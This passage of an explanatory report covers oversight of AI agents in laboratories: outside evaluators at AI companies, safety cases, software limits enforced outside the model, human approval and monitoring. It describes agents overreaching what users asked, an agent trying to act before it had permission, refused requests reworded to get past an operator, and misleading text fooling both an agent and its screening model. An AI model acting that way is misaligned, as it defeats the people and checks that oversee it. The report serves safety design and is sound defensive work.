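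Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen that access after the review. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same report, that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

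Independence is a harder problem than access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic requires evaluators, among other things, to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

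The evaluators are right about this. A critical report could cost Accenture more than the review fee, even if its engineers are excellent. IEC 61508 specifies separate management and resources for this reason. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, including METR, and can presumably choose others next time.

OpenAI's arrangements were less advanced in October. On the 9th, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The statement came during a dispute over its recent dismissal of three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information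 and denies that their safety concerns played any part.

The public record doesn't show who is right. The dispute still matters for review because outside evaluators depend on staff to tell them what isn't in the documents. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the evaluator may learn less, whatever access the contract grants.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

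Most reviews of AI models happen shortly before or after release. OpenAI proposed an earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

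卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review in which a second member of staff looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team that wants to train the model must answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the claims are true.

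This arrangement includes written objections, required answers and the power to stop work, which are all parts of a formal peer review. It goes further than METR's reviews of Anthropic, which gave METR no veto over the model. The dissenting report is a particularly good idea because its author is assigned to find problems and doesn't have to volunteer to raise objections. In the Nimrod case, nobody seems to have been given that job and done it.

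But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. The auditors could make up for this if they are independent and can publish what they find.

By 18 November, OpenAI had gone from proposing safety measures to reporting on their use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that its internal safety advisers "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. To help outsiders judge how well this works, a company could publish one complete case with the dissenting report, the training team's answers and the reasons for the final decision.

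## The controls specified for high-risk tasks, and limits enforced outside the model

Reviewers can show that a task's protections are inadequate, but the analysts have to choose better ones. They work down the order of preference given at the start, from removing the hazard to providing protective equipment. The table applies this order to the invented dosing agent.

| Control | Example for the dosing agent | What could still go wrong |
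|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Fit a supply bottle that holds only 20 mL, too little to overheat the reactor | A technician fits a larger bottle, or a second dose goes in before anyone empties the reactor |
| Substitute | Use a reagent that releases less heat | Someone loads the old reagent |
| Engineer | Cap the pump rate, and cut the pump's power if the reactor gets too hot | A device fails, or someone bypasses it |
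| Instruct | Tell the agent in its prompt never to exceed 5 mL/min | The agent doesn't follow the instruction |
| Protect | Put a shield between the reactor and the technician | The reactor still bursts, and the technician may be reaching round the shield |

The small bottle works because it limits the available heat. Without cooling, a feed of 5 mL/min warms the reactor by 2 °C a minute, so each millilitre adds 0.4 °C. The full 200 mL could add 80 °C if it all reacted before any heat escaped. Twenty millilitres could add only 8 °C, which would take the reactor from its upper operating limit of 70 °C to 78 °C even if the cooling failed completely.

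*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for robotic laboratories, recommends this approach for high-temperature work. Designers limit the total energy that a process can release and make sure that the equipment stays within its limits even if all cooling fails. With this approach, the dosing laboratory would need ten runs instead of one. A technician who changes ten bottles also has more chances to get splashed, so removing one hazard can make another more frequent.

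The easiest way to remove a hazard from an agent's task is often to remove a permission. Du and colleagues describe APEXA, an assistant for X-ray studies of crystals at the Advanced Photon Source. It has 60 tools, but a simple program sends each question to one of five specialist agents, and each agent can use only the tools for its own job. The agent that moves motors has no access to tools that overwrite files, so it can't misuse them, whatever its instructions are.

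### Why a limit in the prompt is weak

A model usually complies with a limit written in its prompt, the text it receives with its task, but nothing forces its next command to comply. The model processes "never exceed 5 mL/min" as text, together with the schedule, the sensor readings and the notebook, so an old notebook entry about running at full rate could also influence the command.

A program outside the model can compare the requested rate with 5 and refuse anything higher. An engineer can check those few lines of code for every possible number, whereas testers can only try a sentence in a prompt many times, and that evidence has the limits described earlier. Du and colleagues therefore tell developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical limits. If the equipment's own software doesn't enforce a limit, the tool that the agent calls should enforce it.

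Some developers add a second model to screen the first one's commands. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, acknowledge that this catches more mistakes but note that a persistent attacker may need to get past it only once. The same misleading text could also fool both models, as with an AI reviewer.

The prompt should also state the limit. An agent told about the 5 mL/min cap can plan a 40-minute run. Without that information, it may repeatedly request 10 mL/min, which gives the limiter more chances to fail. In the safety analysis, though, the laboratory should count only the limiter as a protection.

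### What laboratories and designers specify

The table compares three sets of controls. The first column covers Osprey, the software behind the Accelerator Assistant at Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source. The second lists what Du and colleagues recommend for facilities like their own, and the third describes the design in *Safe-SDL*.

| Control | Osprey | Du and colleagues | *Safe-SDL* |
|---|---|---|---|
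| Access limits | A list of channels the agent may change | Approved kinds of command only, with sole control of the equipment while the agent acts | A lock on the equipment that each command uses |
| Value limits | Bounds and rate limits, checked before each change | Checks in the tool, unless the equipment already enforces them | Limits that depend on the state of the process |
| Isolation | Generated code runs in a restricted environment behind network gateways | Instrument computers on a private network, with tools separate from the agent | Safety checks on dedicated hardware |
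| Approval | For plans, code or individual changes | For changes to an instrument and anything nobody can undo | For every step at low levels of autonomy, less at higher ones |
| Monitoring | No separate layer | Check the result, because a completed command may not have worked | Compare sensor readings with a simulation during the work |
| Stopping | No separate layer | Immediate override by the operator | Automatic abort if the process departs from the prediction |
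| Logs | Every interaction, control-system operation and error | Every tool call, with its inputs and result | Signed records that nobody can alter |

The first column has empty cells because Osprey's published safety layers rely on the accelerator facility to provide alarms and emergency stops, so the hazard analysis has to identify those separately.

Network security guidance covers some of the same controls. In *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, the security company Zentera summarises eight principles for connections into industrial control systems, including limiting exposure, hardening the boundary, logging all connections and planning how to isolate the plant. Zentera argues that all eight apply to agents without modification. That seems right, but none concerns the values sent over the connection, so a perfectly secure network could still deliver a request for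 10 mL/min to the pump.

### Osprey's four layers

The control system at the Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 channels, each a reading or a setting. One bad setting can cause the loss of the electron beam. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, a beam loss typically wastes at least half an hour and interrupts dozens of experiments.

Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, divides Osprey's protections into four layers:

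1. The model writes plans and code as text, inside a sandbox that has no direct access to the control system.
2. A person approves the plan, the code or the individual changes. The Advanced Light Source requires an operator's approval before the agent can change anything.
3. Every change passes through a program that checks whether the channel is on the permitted list, whether the value is within its bounds, and whether changes are arriving too fast.
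4. The approved script runs in a restricted environment, and network gateways separate it from other systems.

In the experiment with the magnetic device described earlier, the model first planned the measurement script, then specified the form of the results, and then wrote the code. The software analysed the code before it ran. By default, scripts can read data but not change settings, so the sweep needed a separate mode with write access.

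The four layers, which Hellert calls independent, don't all protect against the same mistakes. Suppose the model writes a script that sets a magnet to the wrong value. The sandbox stops the model from sending the value itself, but the script will send it later. The network gateways must let the script reach the magnet because the script is meant to set it. If the value is within the magnet's bounds, only the operator can catch the error. If the script tries to change a forbidden channel instead, the third layer can block it even if the operator carelessly approved the script.

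A design with four layers may have only one that protects against a given mistake. An analyst should note beside each dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis which layers would stop it. The third layer deserves particular attention because its bounds apply to one channel at a time. Two settings can each be within bounds but dangerous together, such as a normal pump rate with the stirrer off.

### How much operating evidence there is

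Most of the published evidence from the Advanced Light Source comes from one experiment. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* reports that the agent completed it within the operators' usual safety constraints, but doesn't describe an attempt to exceed a limit, so it is weak evidence that the limits work. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, one successful run supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 95%. *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source*, by Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, describes the same experiment, so it doesn't add a second success.

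Osprey has nevertheless spread quickly. *Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, beyond the US accelerators, teams are applying its architecture at the ITER fusion experiment and the Extremely Large Telescope. This suggests that facilities find the software useful, but it is little evidence that the software is safe.

Du and colleagues give the most informative account of Osprey's daily use, at the Advanced Photon Source accelerator. Most of its tasks there only involve reading data. In one case, the agent searched two years of records to find the beam monitors that failed most often. In another, it looked for the source of a 60 Hz wobble in the beam and found one magnet power supply that stood out, which staff now plan to inspect.

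When the agent does change settings, it mostly runs procedures that people have already written. To measure beam quality in the injector, for example, it chooses the configuration and starts an existing magnet scan. Using an existing scan is a strong control because reviewers can examine it once and then concentrate on the few choices left to the agent. Osprey also allows an agent to write its own control logic, so a laboratory has to decide whether it is approving existing procedures or logic the agent writes.

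The accelerator has two weaknesses that better limits on individual channels wouldn't fix. All its equipment belongs to one control system with a few million channels, so no natural boundary confines an agent to one instrument. Osprey also has no way yet to resolve conflicts between agents that try to change the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this hasn't caused practical problems while write access is so limited, but they expect to need a solution as more agents run at once.

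A queue can solve part of that problem. On the facility's beamlines, the stations where scientists use the X-rays, the BAIT MCP program sends commands through a queue so that two of them don't collide. This protects only queued commands from each other. The program can't detect an operator who moves the same motor by hand or a second program that connects directly. To prevent those conflicts, the laboratory would need a lock on the motor itself or a rule that nobody else touches it.

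Osprey used its own planner in the published experiment, but its *Architecture Overview* now shows Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, in that role, with safety checks between it and the tools. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model, because a facility that replaces the planner can keep its bounds and permitted channels, even though the old planner's test results no longer apply. A reviewer should also inspect the installed settings directly, since the documentation for release 0.10.6 carried a warning about missing content and outdated references.

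### A safe machine can still run a dangerous process

Machine limits protect equipment from commands outside its range, but they don't necessarily protect the work. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers of material. The agent has no safety logic of its own, so a server enforces the limits and checks that the agent has permission for each change.

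The paper acknowledges three limitations. The server has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can respect every machine limit and still produce a bad mirror. Some important rules, including limits on how fast the power rises and how long a run lasts, are project policy that the machine doesn't enforce. The team also hasn't tested the server against deliberate attempts to break it.

The same gap that wastes time and material on a bad mirror could burst a reactor in the dosing laboratory. The chemistry requires a limit of 5 mL/min, but the pump itself can run safely at 10 mL/min, and a pump engineer might reasonably set the limit there. Someone therefore has to carry the lower number from the hazard analysis into the software.

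*Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for beamlines that lets an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate instruments. The software checks permissions and records what happens, but the paper says these checks mainly reduce mistakes and provide accountability, and are "not a primary safety mechanism". Motion limits in the device controllers protect the equipment, and separate hardware protects people from radiation.

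The platform automatically builds the agent's list of tools from every registered device each time it starts. This saves work and keeps the list accurate, but a newly installed device could become available to the agent before anyone has analysed it. A laboratory that uses this feature should block new devices by default until someone has screened them.

*A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) describes agents used at NSLS-II, another US X-ray facility. The agents can request measurements, but a safety interlock that they can't interact with determines whether those measurements run. Users can also disable the autonomous functions without stopping the facility, because its basic operation doesn't depend on them. This makes it easier to switch off an agent that is behaving oddly.

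### Rules on sequences of tool calls

A list of permitted tools can't prevent harm that comes from using them in the wrong combination. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague, with all three tools working as intended.

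They begin with STPA to find such hazards, then turn each requirement into a rule that software can check. Software can check "Never put data in an email if it is private to someone other than the recipient", as long as the data is labeled, but "Don't reveal private information" is too vague because a model would have to interpret it. There are four types of rule, and the last column of the table shows them adapted to the invented dosing agent.

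| Rule | Calendar agent | Dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details may not enter an email | Notebook text may not influence a pump command |
| Require | An email to every participant must follow each change to an event | A temperature reading less than 1 minute old must come before each pump command |
| Allow | The first email to each participant needs no confirmation | The agent may set the pump to 0 at any time |
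| Confirm | The user must agree before private information goes into an email | The operator must agree before the first run with a new bottle |

The "allow" setting matters because it lets the agent stop the pump without waiting for permission. If an operator 15 minutes away had to approve the stop, this safe action could come too late. Requiring confirmation only in a few uncertain cases also reduces the number of requests that people might approve without reading.

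A program outside the agent would intercept every call and apply the rules. It would rely on the labels each tool attaches to its data, such as "private" or "untrusted", and it could ask the user when data is labeled "unsure". A wrong label would defeat the rule. For example, if the calendar marked the medical appointment as public, the program would let the email through.

The "block" rule for the notebook is also hard to enforce without making the agent less useful. Once a model has read a notebook entry, the text can affect everything it writes afterwards. Strict enforcement means refusing every pump command from an agent that has read the notebook. A laboratory could instead use one agent to read the notebook and another to run the pump, and pass only checked numbers between them.

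Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of events that violate a requirement. Alloy soon found ways for private data to leak when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants with the rules in place, which matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

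Alloy searched only up to a fixed size, so a longer sequence could still contain a leak. It also checked a model of the calendar agent rather than working software, and the team had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls. The approach suits hazards that depend on the order of actions or the source of information, but it needs an addition to handle a hazard that depends on temperature. Doshi and colleagues accept that it may be right to give agents little or no autonomy in safety-critical work.

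### A pump limit that changes with temperature

A fixed cap on pump rate is the same whether the reactor is cool or hot. A *control barrier function* makes the limit depend on the state of the process. It combines a measure of how far the process is from danger with a rule for how fast that distance may shrink. *Safe-SDL* proposes placing such limits between the AI's commands and the equipment.

The example here uses a second invented reactor, which holds less liquid than the first, so that each millilitre of reagent heats it by 3 °C. Let *T* be the temperature in °C, *u* the pump rate in mL/min, and *t* the time in minutes. The coolant is at 20 °C and removes more heat as the reactor gets hotter:

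dT/dt = 3u − 0.1(T − 20)

The distance from danger is h = 80 − T, and the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −0.2h

The reactor may therefore warm by at most 2 °C a minute when it is 10 °C below the limit, and by at most 0.2 °C a minute when it is 1 °C below. If the rule always holds, the margin satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−0.2t). The right-hand side gets smaller but never reaches zero, so a reactor that starts below 80 °C stays below it.

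To get a limit for the pump, the engineer uses the fact that h falls exactly as fast as T rises, and substitutes the first equation into the rule:

−3u + 0.1(T − 20) ≥ −0.2(80 − T)

3u ≤ 14 − 0.1T

u ≤ (14 − 0.1T)/3

| Temperature | Highest rate allowed | Warming at that rate | Warming at 10 mL/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 4.00 mL/min | 12 °C a minute | 30 °C a minute |
| 60 °C | 2.67 mL/min | 4 °C a minute | 26 °C a minute |
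| 70 °C | 2.33 mL/min | 2 °C a minute | 25 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | 2.00 mL/min | None | 24 °C a minute |

If the agent requests 10 mL/min at 70 °C, the limiter cuts the flow to 2.33 mL/min. Without the limiter, the reactor would pass 80 °C in about 25 seconds at the requested rate. A request for 2 mL/min would go through unchanged. When a system has several commands and several limits, the version in *Safe-SDL* searches for the permitted combination closest to the agent's request.

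When the limiter lowers a requested rate, it can hide a mistake, as it did when the agent in the FMEA sent a rate in the wrong unit. It can also make the agent miscount the volume delivered. An agent that requested 10 mL/min and was not told of the reduction would count 100 mL after 10 minutes, although less than 24 mL had gone in. The limiter should therefore report every reduction to the agent and the operator, and reject requests that make no sense.

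The 0.2 in the rule is a design choice. Replacing it with 1 would allow 5 mL/min at 70 °C, but the limiter would have to slow the pump much more sharply as the reactor approached 80 °C. That works only if the sensor and pump respond quickly enough.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof is sound, but it applies only to the equations, not to the real reactor. If the thermocouple reads 5 °C low and the agent keeps requesting a higher pump rate, the reactor settles at 82.5 °C. If the temperature readings freeze, the pump stays at its last permitted rate, and a reactor that was running at the limit reaches 80 °C after about seven minutes, whatever its starting temperature.

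A cooling failure is worse because the formula assumes that a hotter reactor loses more heat. It still allows 2 mL/min at 80 °C and doesn't reduce the rate to zero until 140 °C. The laboratory therefore needs a separate temperature trip that stops the pump, and the trip needs its own thermocouple for the reasons given earlier.

A fixed cap of 2 mL/min would also keep this reactor below 80 °C while the cooling works, and it needs no thermometer. The barrier function allows a third more flow at 60 °C. The analysts must judge whether the faster run justifies depending on a sensor and an equation, and for a single pump the simpler cap will often be better. Barrier functions are more useful where no fixed limit is both safe and practical, such as for a robot arm that must slow down only when it is near something.

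### How unreacted reagent breaks the guarantee

The first equation also assumes that each millilitre releases its heat at once. Reagent can instead collect in the reactor and react later, which is why the earlier analysis required the stirrer to run before the pump. Let *m* be the amount of unreacted reagent in millilitres, and suppose that it reacts at a rate of 0.5m per minute while the stirrer is on:

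dm/dt = u − 0.5m

dT/dt = 1.5m − 0.1(T − 20)

The pump rate *u* no longer appears in the equation for temperature. The pump changes the amount of unreacted reagent, which affects the temperature later. If the reactor is already warming too fast, even stopping the pump can't slow the warming at that moment. This violates the assumption, stated in *Safe-SDL*, that the commands have enough influence on the quantity the limit protects.

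Suppose the stirrer stops when the reactor is at 70 °C with no unreacted reagent in it, and the agent keeps requesting 10 mL/min. Nothing reacts, so the reactor cools to about 38 °C over the next 10 minutes, and the limiter raises the permitted rate from 2.33 to about 3.4 mL/min as it cools. At the end of the 10 minutes, about 29 mL of unreacted reagent has collected.

When the stirrer restarts, the reactor reaches about 92 °C within four minutes, even if the limiter stops the pump immediately. The limiter followed its formula throughout and made the accident worse, because the formula counts missing heat as spare cooling. A real reaction would probably be more violent, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

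### Counting the heat still to come

*Safe-SDL* adapts a procedure from databases to simulate a command before carrying it out. The software records the request, locks the equipment and reads the sensors, simulates the whole operation, and checks the result against the limits. It sends the command only after these steps, then confirms that the equipment reached the expected state. Unlike a failed database operation, adding reagent to a reactor cannot be undone, so nearly all of the protection has to come from the checks before the command.

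The paper illustrates this with an AI planner that proposes to inject a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the safety software rejects the command and prompts the planner for a slower plan. The planner then proposes to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts. A limiter that checked only the current temperature might have allowed the injection, because the reactor was still within its limits when the request arrived.

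The paper calls this a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give measured temperatures, so the example is best read as an illustration of the design, not as evidence that the design has prevented an accident. The result would depend on how accurately the simulator models the reaction. The paper says new reactions may need cautious assumptions until someone has measured their heat.

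The other way is to choose a better measure of danger. If all the unreacted reagent reacted before any heat escaped, the temperature would reach T + 3m. The engineer can limit that figure instead, with h = 80 − T − 3m. Adding the two equations in the right proportion brings the pump rate back:

d(T + 3m)/dt = 3u − 0.1(T − 20)

With the same rule as before, the limit becomes:

u ≤ (14 − 0.1T − 0.6m)/3

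Each millilitre of unreacted reagent now lowers the permitted rate. In the same 10 minutes with the stirrer off, the pump could add only about 13 mL. If the pump then stopped, the reactor could not go above 79 °C, even if the cooling failed just as the stirrer restarted.

This laboratory has no instrument that measures *m*. Software could estimate it from the volume pumped and the heat released, but an estimate that is too low would bring the hazard back. The cautious alternative is to assume that none of the reagent in the reactor has reacted. At 60 °C, there is room for 20 °C of warming. Each millilitre accounts for 3 °C, so the limit is just under 7 mL. The engineer could program that limit into the pump or fit a 5 mL bottle.

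## Human approval, monitoring and stopping

A limit on the pump blocks only commands that someone has already judged dangerous. An agent can stay within every limit and still do harm, for example by starting a run after a technician has loaded the wrong bottle. Laboratories therefore also have people approve, monitor and, when necessary, stop the agent's work. These measures help only if someone or something detects the problem and acts before harm occurs.

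### What a person approves

Osprey can prompt a person to approve a plan, a piece of code or a single change, and other systems prompt a person to approve a whole campaign of experiments at once. The table applies these four kinds of approval to the hypothetical dosing agent.

| Approval of | Example | What the person can judge | What the person can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign | 25 runs this week, each of 200 mL at up to 5 mL/min | The goal, the limits and the total amount of reagent | The individual steps, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet |
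| A plan | Today's doses and their times | The order, the quantities and any missing steps | Whether the reactor will be in the expected state when each step begins |
| Code | The script that runs the doses | The exact commands and units, if the person can read code | What other programs the script calls, unless they open those too |
| A single write | Set the pump to 5 mL/min now | Whether the value suits the current readings | Where the command fits in the sequence, and what the sequence adds up to |

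Approving smaller pieces of work isn't always safer. If the agent adjusts the pump once a minute, a 40-minute run produces 40 approval requests, and five runs a day produce 200. Each request can look harmless even when the combined actions are dangerous, because a mistaken second dose consists of the same commands as the first. Approving a whole campaign at once gives the person time to think, but software then has to enforce the limits.

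A person can approve a command without having seen the code it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it permits everything the script does. An approval request should therefore describe both the command and its effect on the equipment.

Plans are easier to read, but reviewers can overlook missing steps. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes an agent at PNNL that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. An engineer who knew the robot well helped the agent correct its plans for five experiments. The plans improved considerably, but the engineer missed that one lacked a stirring command and that another assigned stirring and capping to the wrong plates. In the dosing laboratory, a missing stirring command could let unreacted reagent build up. Rock-Torcivia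 (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, lists human review before execution among the system's safeguards. The five-experiment test involved only one engineer, but it suggests that software should check for routine steps such as stirring so that the reviewer can concentrate on the chemistry.

### How often people approve without reading

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and didn't use a representative sample, so 61% isn't an estimate for all developers. The findings still suggest that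 someone who checks an agent's results carefully may not check its actions with the same care.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence because researchers know which requests people should refuse. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested approval in an experiment where 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. It compared three arrangements: a person approved each action, an AI model reviewed each action, or people wrote rules in advance about matters such as spending money and deleting files. The rules could also refer a decision back to the person.

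*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. The requests described each action without recommending approval, so leading questions don't explain the approvals. But the participants had no professional software background and nothing real to lose, so a reactor operator might be more careful.

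Some users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information to judge it. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm. The paper explains, plausibly, that people who face hundreds of requests in a session will look for a way to turn them off.

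### When approval counts as a control

An approval step reduces risk only if it meets five conditions:

- **Time.** The person can examine the request before the action becomes urgent. The on-call operator can approve tomorrow's plan but can't respond in time to a cooling failure.
- **Information.** The person sees the proposed action, its expected effect and the state of the equipment, from a source other than the agent.
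- **Competence.** The person knows enough to recognise a bad request. In the PNNL tests, three data scientists and software engineers answered the agent's questions about the experiments. For the simpler experiments, the resulting plans were less accurate than when the agent used its own judgement.
- **Authority.** The person can refuse without needing the manager's permission, even when the refusal delays a run.
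- **A checked refusal rate.** The laboratory has measured how often the person refuses requests that are dangerous.

The overall approval rate can't replace that measurement. An operator who approves 930 of 1,000 requests may be doing a good job if nearly all of them are harmless. But suppose 20 are dangerous and a tired operator refuses 70 at random. The approval rate is still 93%, but on average the operator catches only 1.4 of the 20 dangerous requests.

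A laboratory can measure the refusal rate by planting dangerous requests while the reactor contains water. If the operator refuses all 20 planted requests, the formula for tests without a failure supports the claim that the operator misses fewer than 14 in 100 dangerous requests. This estimate is optimistic if the operator knows about the test and reads more carefully that day.

An agent can also reword a refused request and ask again. As with repeated commands to the limiter, repetition makes a failure more likely. An operator who catches each bad request 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of approving at least one of five versions, if the attempts are independent. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach, which would help.

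### A laboratory agent with approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) described an agent that worked under a single approval for a whole campaign. The agent controlled measurements on an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, to find which oxidant produced the most of a particular dye. It proposed the set of reactions, chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared all 28 samples by hand.

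A researcher then approved the campaign's limits: its objective, the measurement method, the samples the agent could use, the volume of each injection into the instrument, and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. Within those limits, the agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results, repeated some doubtful samples and ranked the oxidants. The longest period without a message from the researcher was about eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

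The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission. Three repeated an identical request, three asked for a sample that was already in the queue, and the other five involved an existing campaign or a busy instrument. These refusals are good evidence that the checks catch routine mistakes, but weak evidence that they would catch dangerous chemistry, because they test only whether an action is permitted and don't assess the hazards of the experiment.

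About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. The change did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But in the dosing laboratory, the same shortcut could raise the pump limit from 5 to 10 mL/min without anyone checking the cooling. That laboratory needs a quick, approved way to change limits, and its software should not run if the current limits differ from the approved ones.

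The system also has an emergency stop, designed to refuse new submissions and hold the campaign until a person releases it, while letting an injection already under way finish. Nobody used it during the physical campaign. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a pause triggered by a specified condition, such as an abnormal result, to let a person decide whether to continue.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, May 2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the agent can read laboratory data by itself but needs the user's explicit approval for every operation that changes something. If Liu's agent had followed this rule, someone would have had to approve each of the 13 samples during those eight and a half hours.

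The rule is less strict than it sounds, because submitting a whole series of experiments can be a single operation. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent in simulated laboratories, where it wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 97% of 65 trials. In one of the two failures, the agent mixed colours without first fetching a beaker, and a person approving that protocol would have had to notice the missing step.

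For the dosing agent, it is probably better to approve each campaign, enforce its limits in software, and require separate approval for rare events such as the first run with a new bottle. The operator would then receive few enough requests to read them properly.

### Monitoring by sensors, rules and models

Monitoring can catch problems that nobody could have seen at approval. A *sensor* measures a physical quantity, so a flow meter can show that the pump is still delivering reagent after the agent has reported that it was off.

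A *rule* compares measurements with a limit or with each other. "Stop the pump if the reactor reaches 70 °C" is a simple rule. Another rule, "stop the pump if reagent is flowing and the reactor is cooling unexpectedly", could catch the stirrer failure described earlier. Rules can also monitor the agent itself, as the check on repeated requests did in Liu's laboratory.

A *model* estimates something that the sensors don't measure directly. A simulation can predict the reactor's temperature from the pump rate and flag a difference from the real reading. An image model can recognise a person lying on the floor. Models can cover situations that nobody has written a rule for, but it is harder to predict when they will be wrong.

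An alarm also has to reach something that can respond in time. In the dosing laboratory, the temperature trip can do this, but the on-call operator cannot.

### Chemist Eye

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of Liverpool. Infrared cameras measure temperatures at chosen places, and a rule treats anything above a set temperature as a possible fire. Models that can answer questions about images check whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone seems to have collapsed. A model also decides where the mobile robots should go to stay clear of the danger.

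The published figures are 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 runs, checks each one once, and has a real hazard in 10 of them. If the system is right 88% of the time whether or not there is a hazard, it misses 1.2 hazards on average and raises about 119 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms are real, so people may start to ignore the alarms.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The table applies three of the paper's more detailed results to the same 1,000 checks. The models LLaVA-Phi3 and LLaVA-7B answer questions about images, and YOLOv8-pose detects the positions of people's bodies.

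| Detector | Hazards missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed person, LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.3 | 168 |
| Collapsed person, YOLOv8-pose | 3.7 | 23 |
| Missing lab coat, LLaVA-7B | 1.4 | 92 |

LLaVA-Phi3 is much better than YOLOv8-pose at finding a collapsed person, but it raises seven times as many false alarms. That could be acceptable if an alarm only makes a robot pause while somebody looks, but it would not be if each alarm ended a run and ruined the batch. More frequent checks would produce more false alarms, and they might still miss the person if the same obstruction stays in front of the camera.

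The model achieved the 95% figure for decisions when choosing robot positions from a list that already excluded places near the danger. The best results were 19 successes in 20 attempts, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 22%. When LLaVA-7B had the full list of positions in the fire tests, it succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts, so much of the safety came from the rule that removed dangerous positions.

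The tests used laboratory recordings and simulated emergencies, with no real fires or injuries. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions", and would use them to alert people alongside ordinary fire alarms and emergency controls. Newer models may perform better, but false alarms will still be a problem because hazards are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 checks involve a hazard, a model that catches all 10 can raise false alarms on no more than about 1% of the safe checks if at least half its alarms are to be real.

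### Stopping the agent and stopping the process

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the equipment it controls. The hypothetical dosing laboratory has three obvious ways to stop, and they affect the reactor differently.

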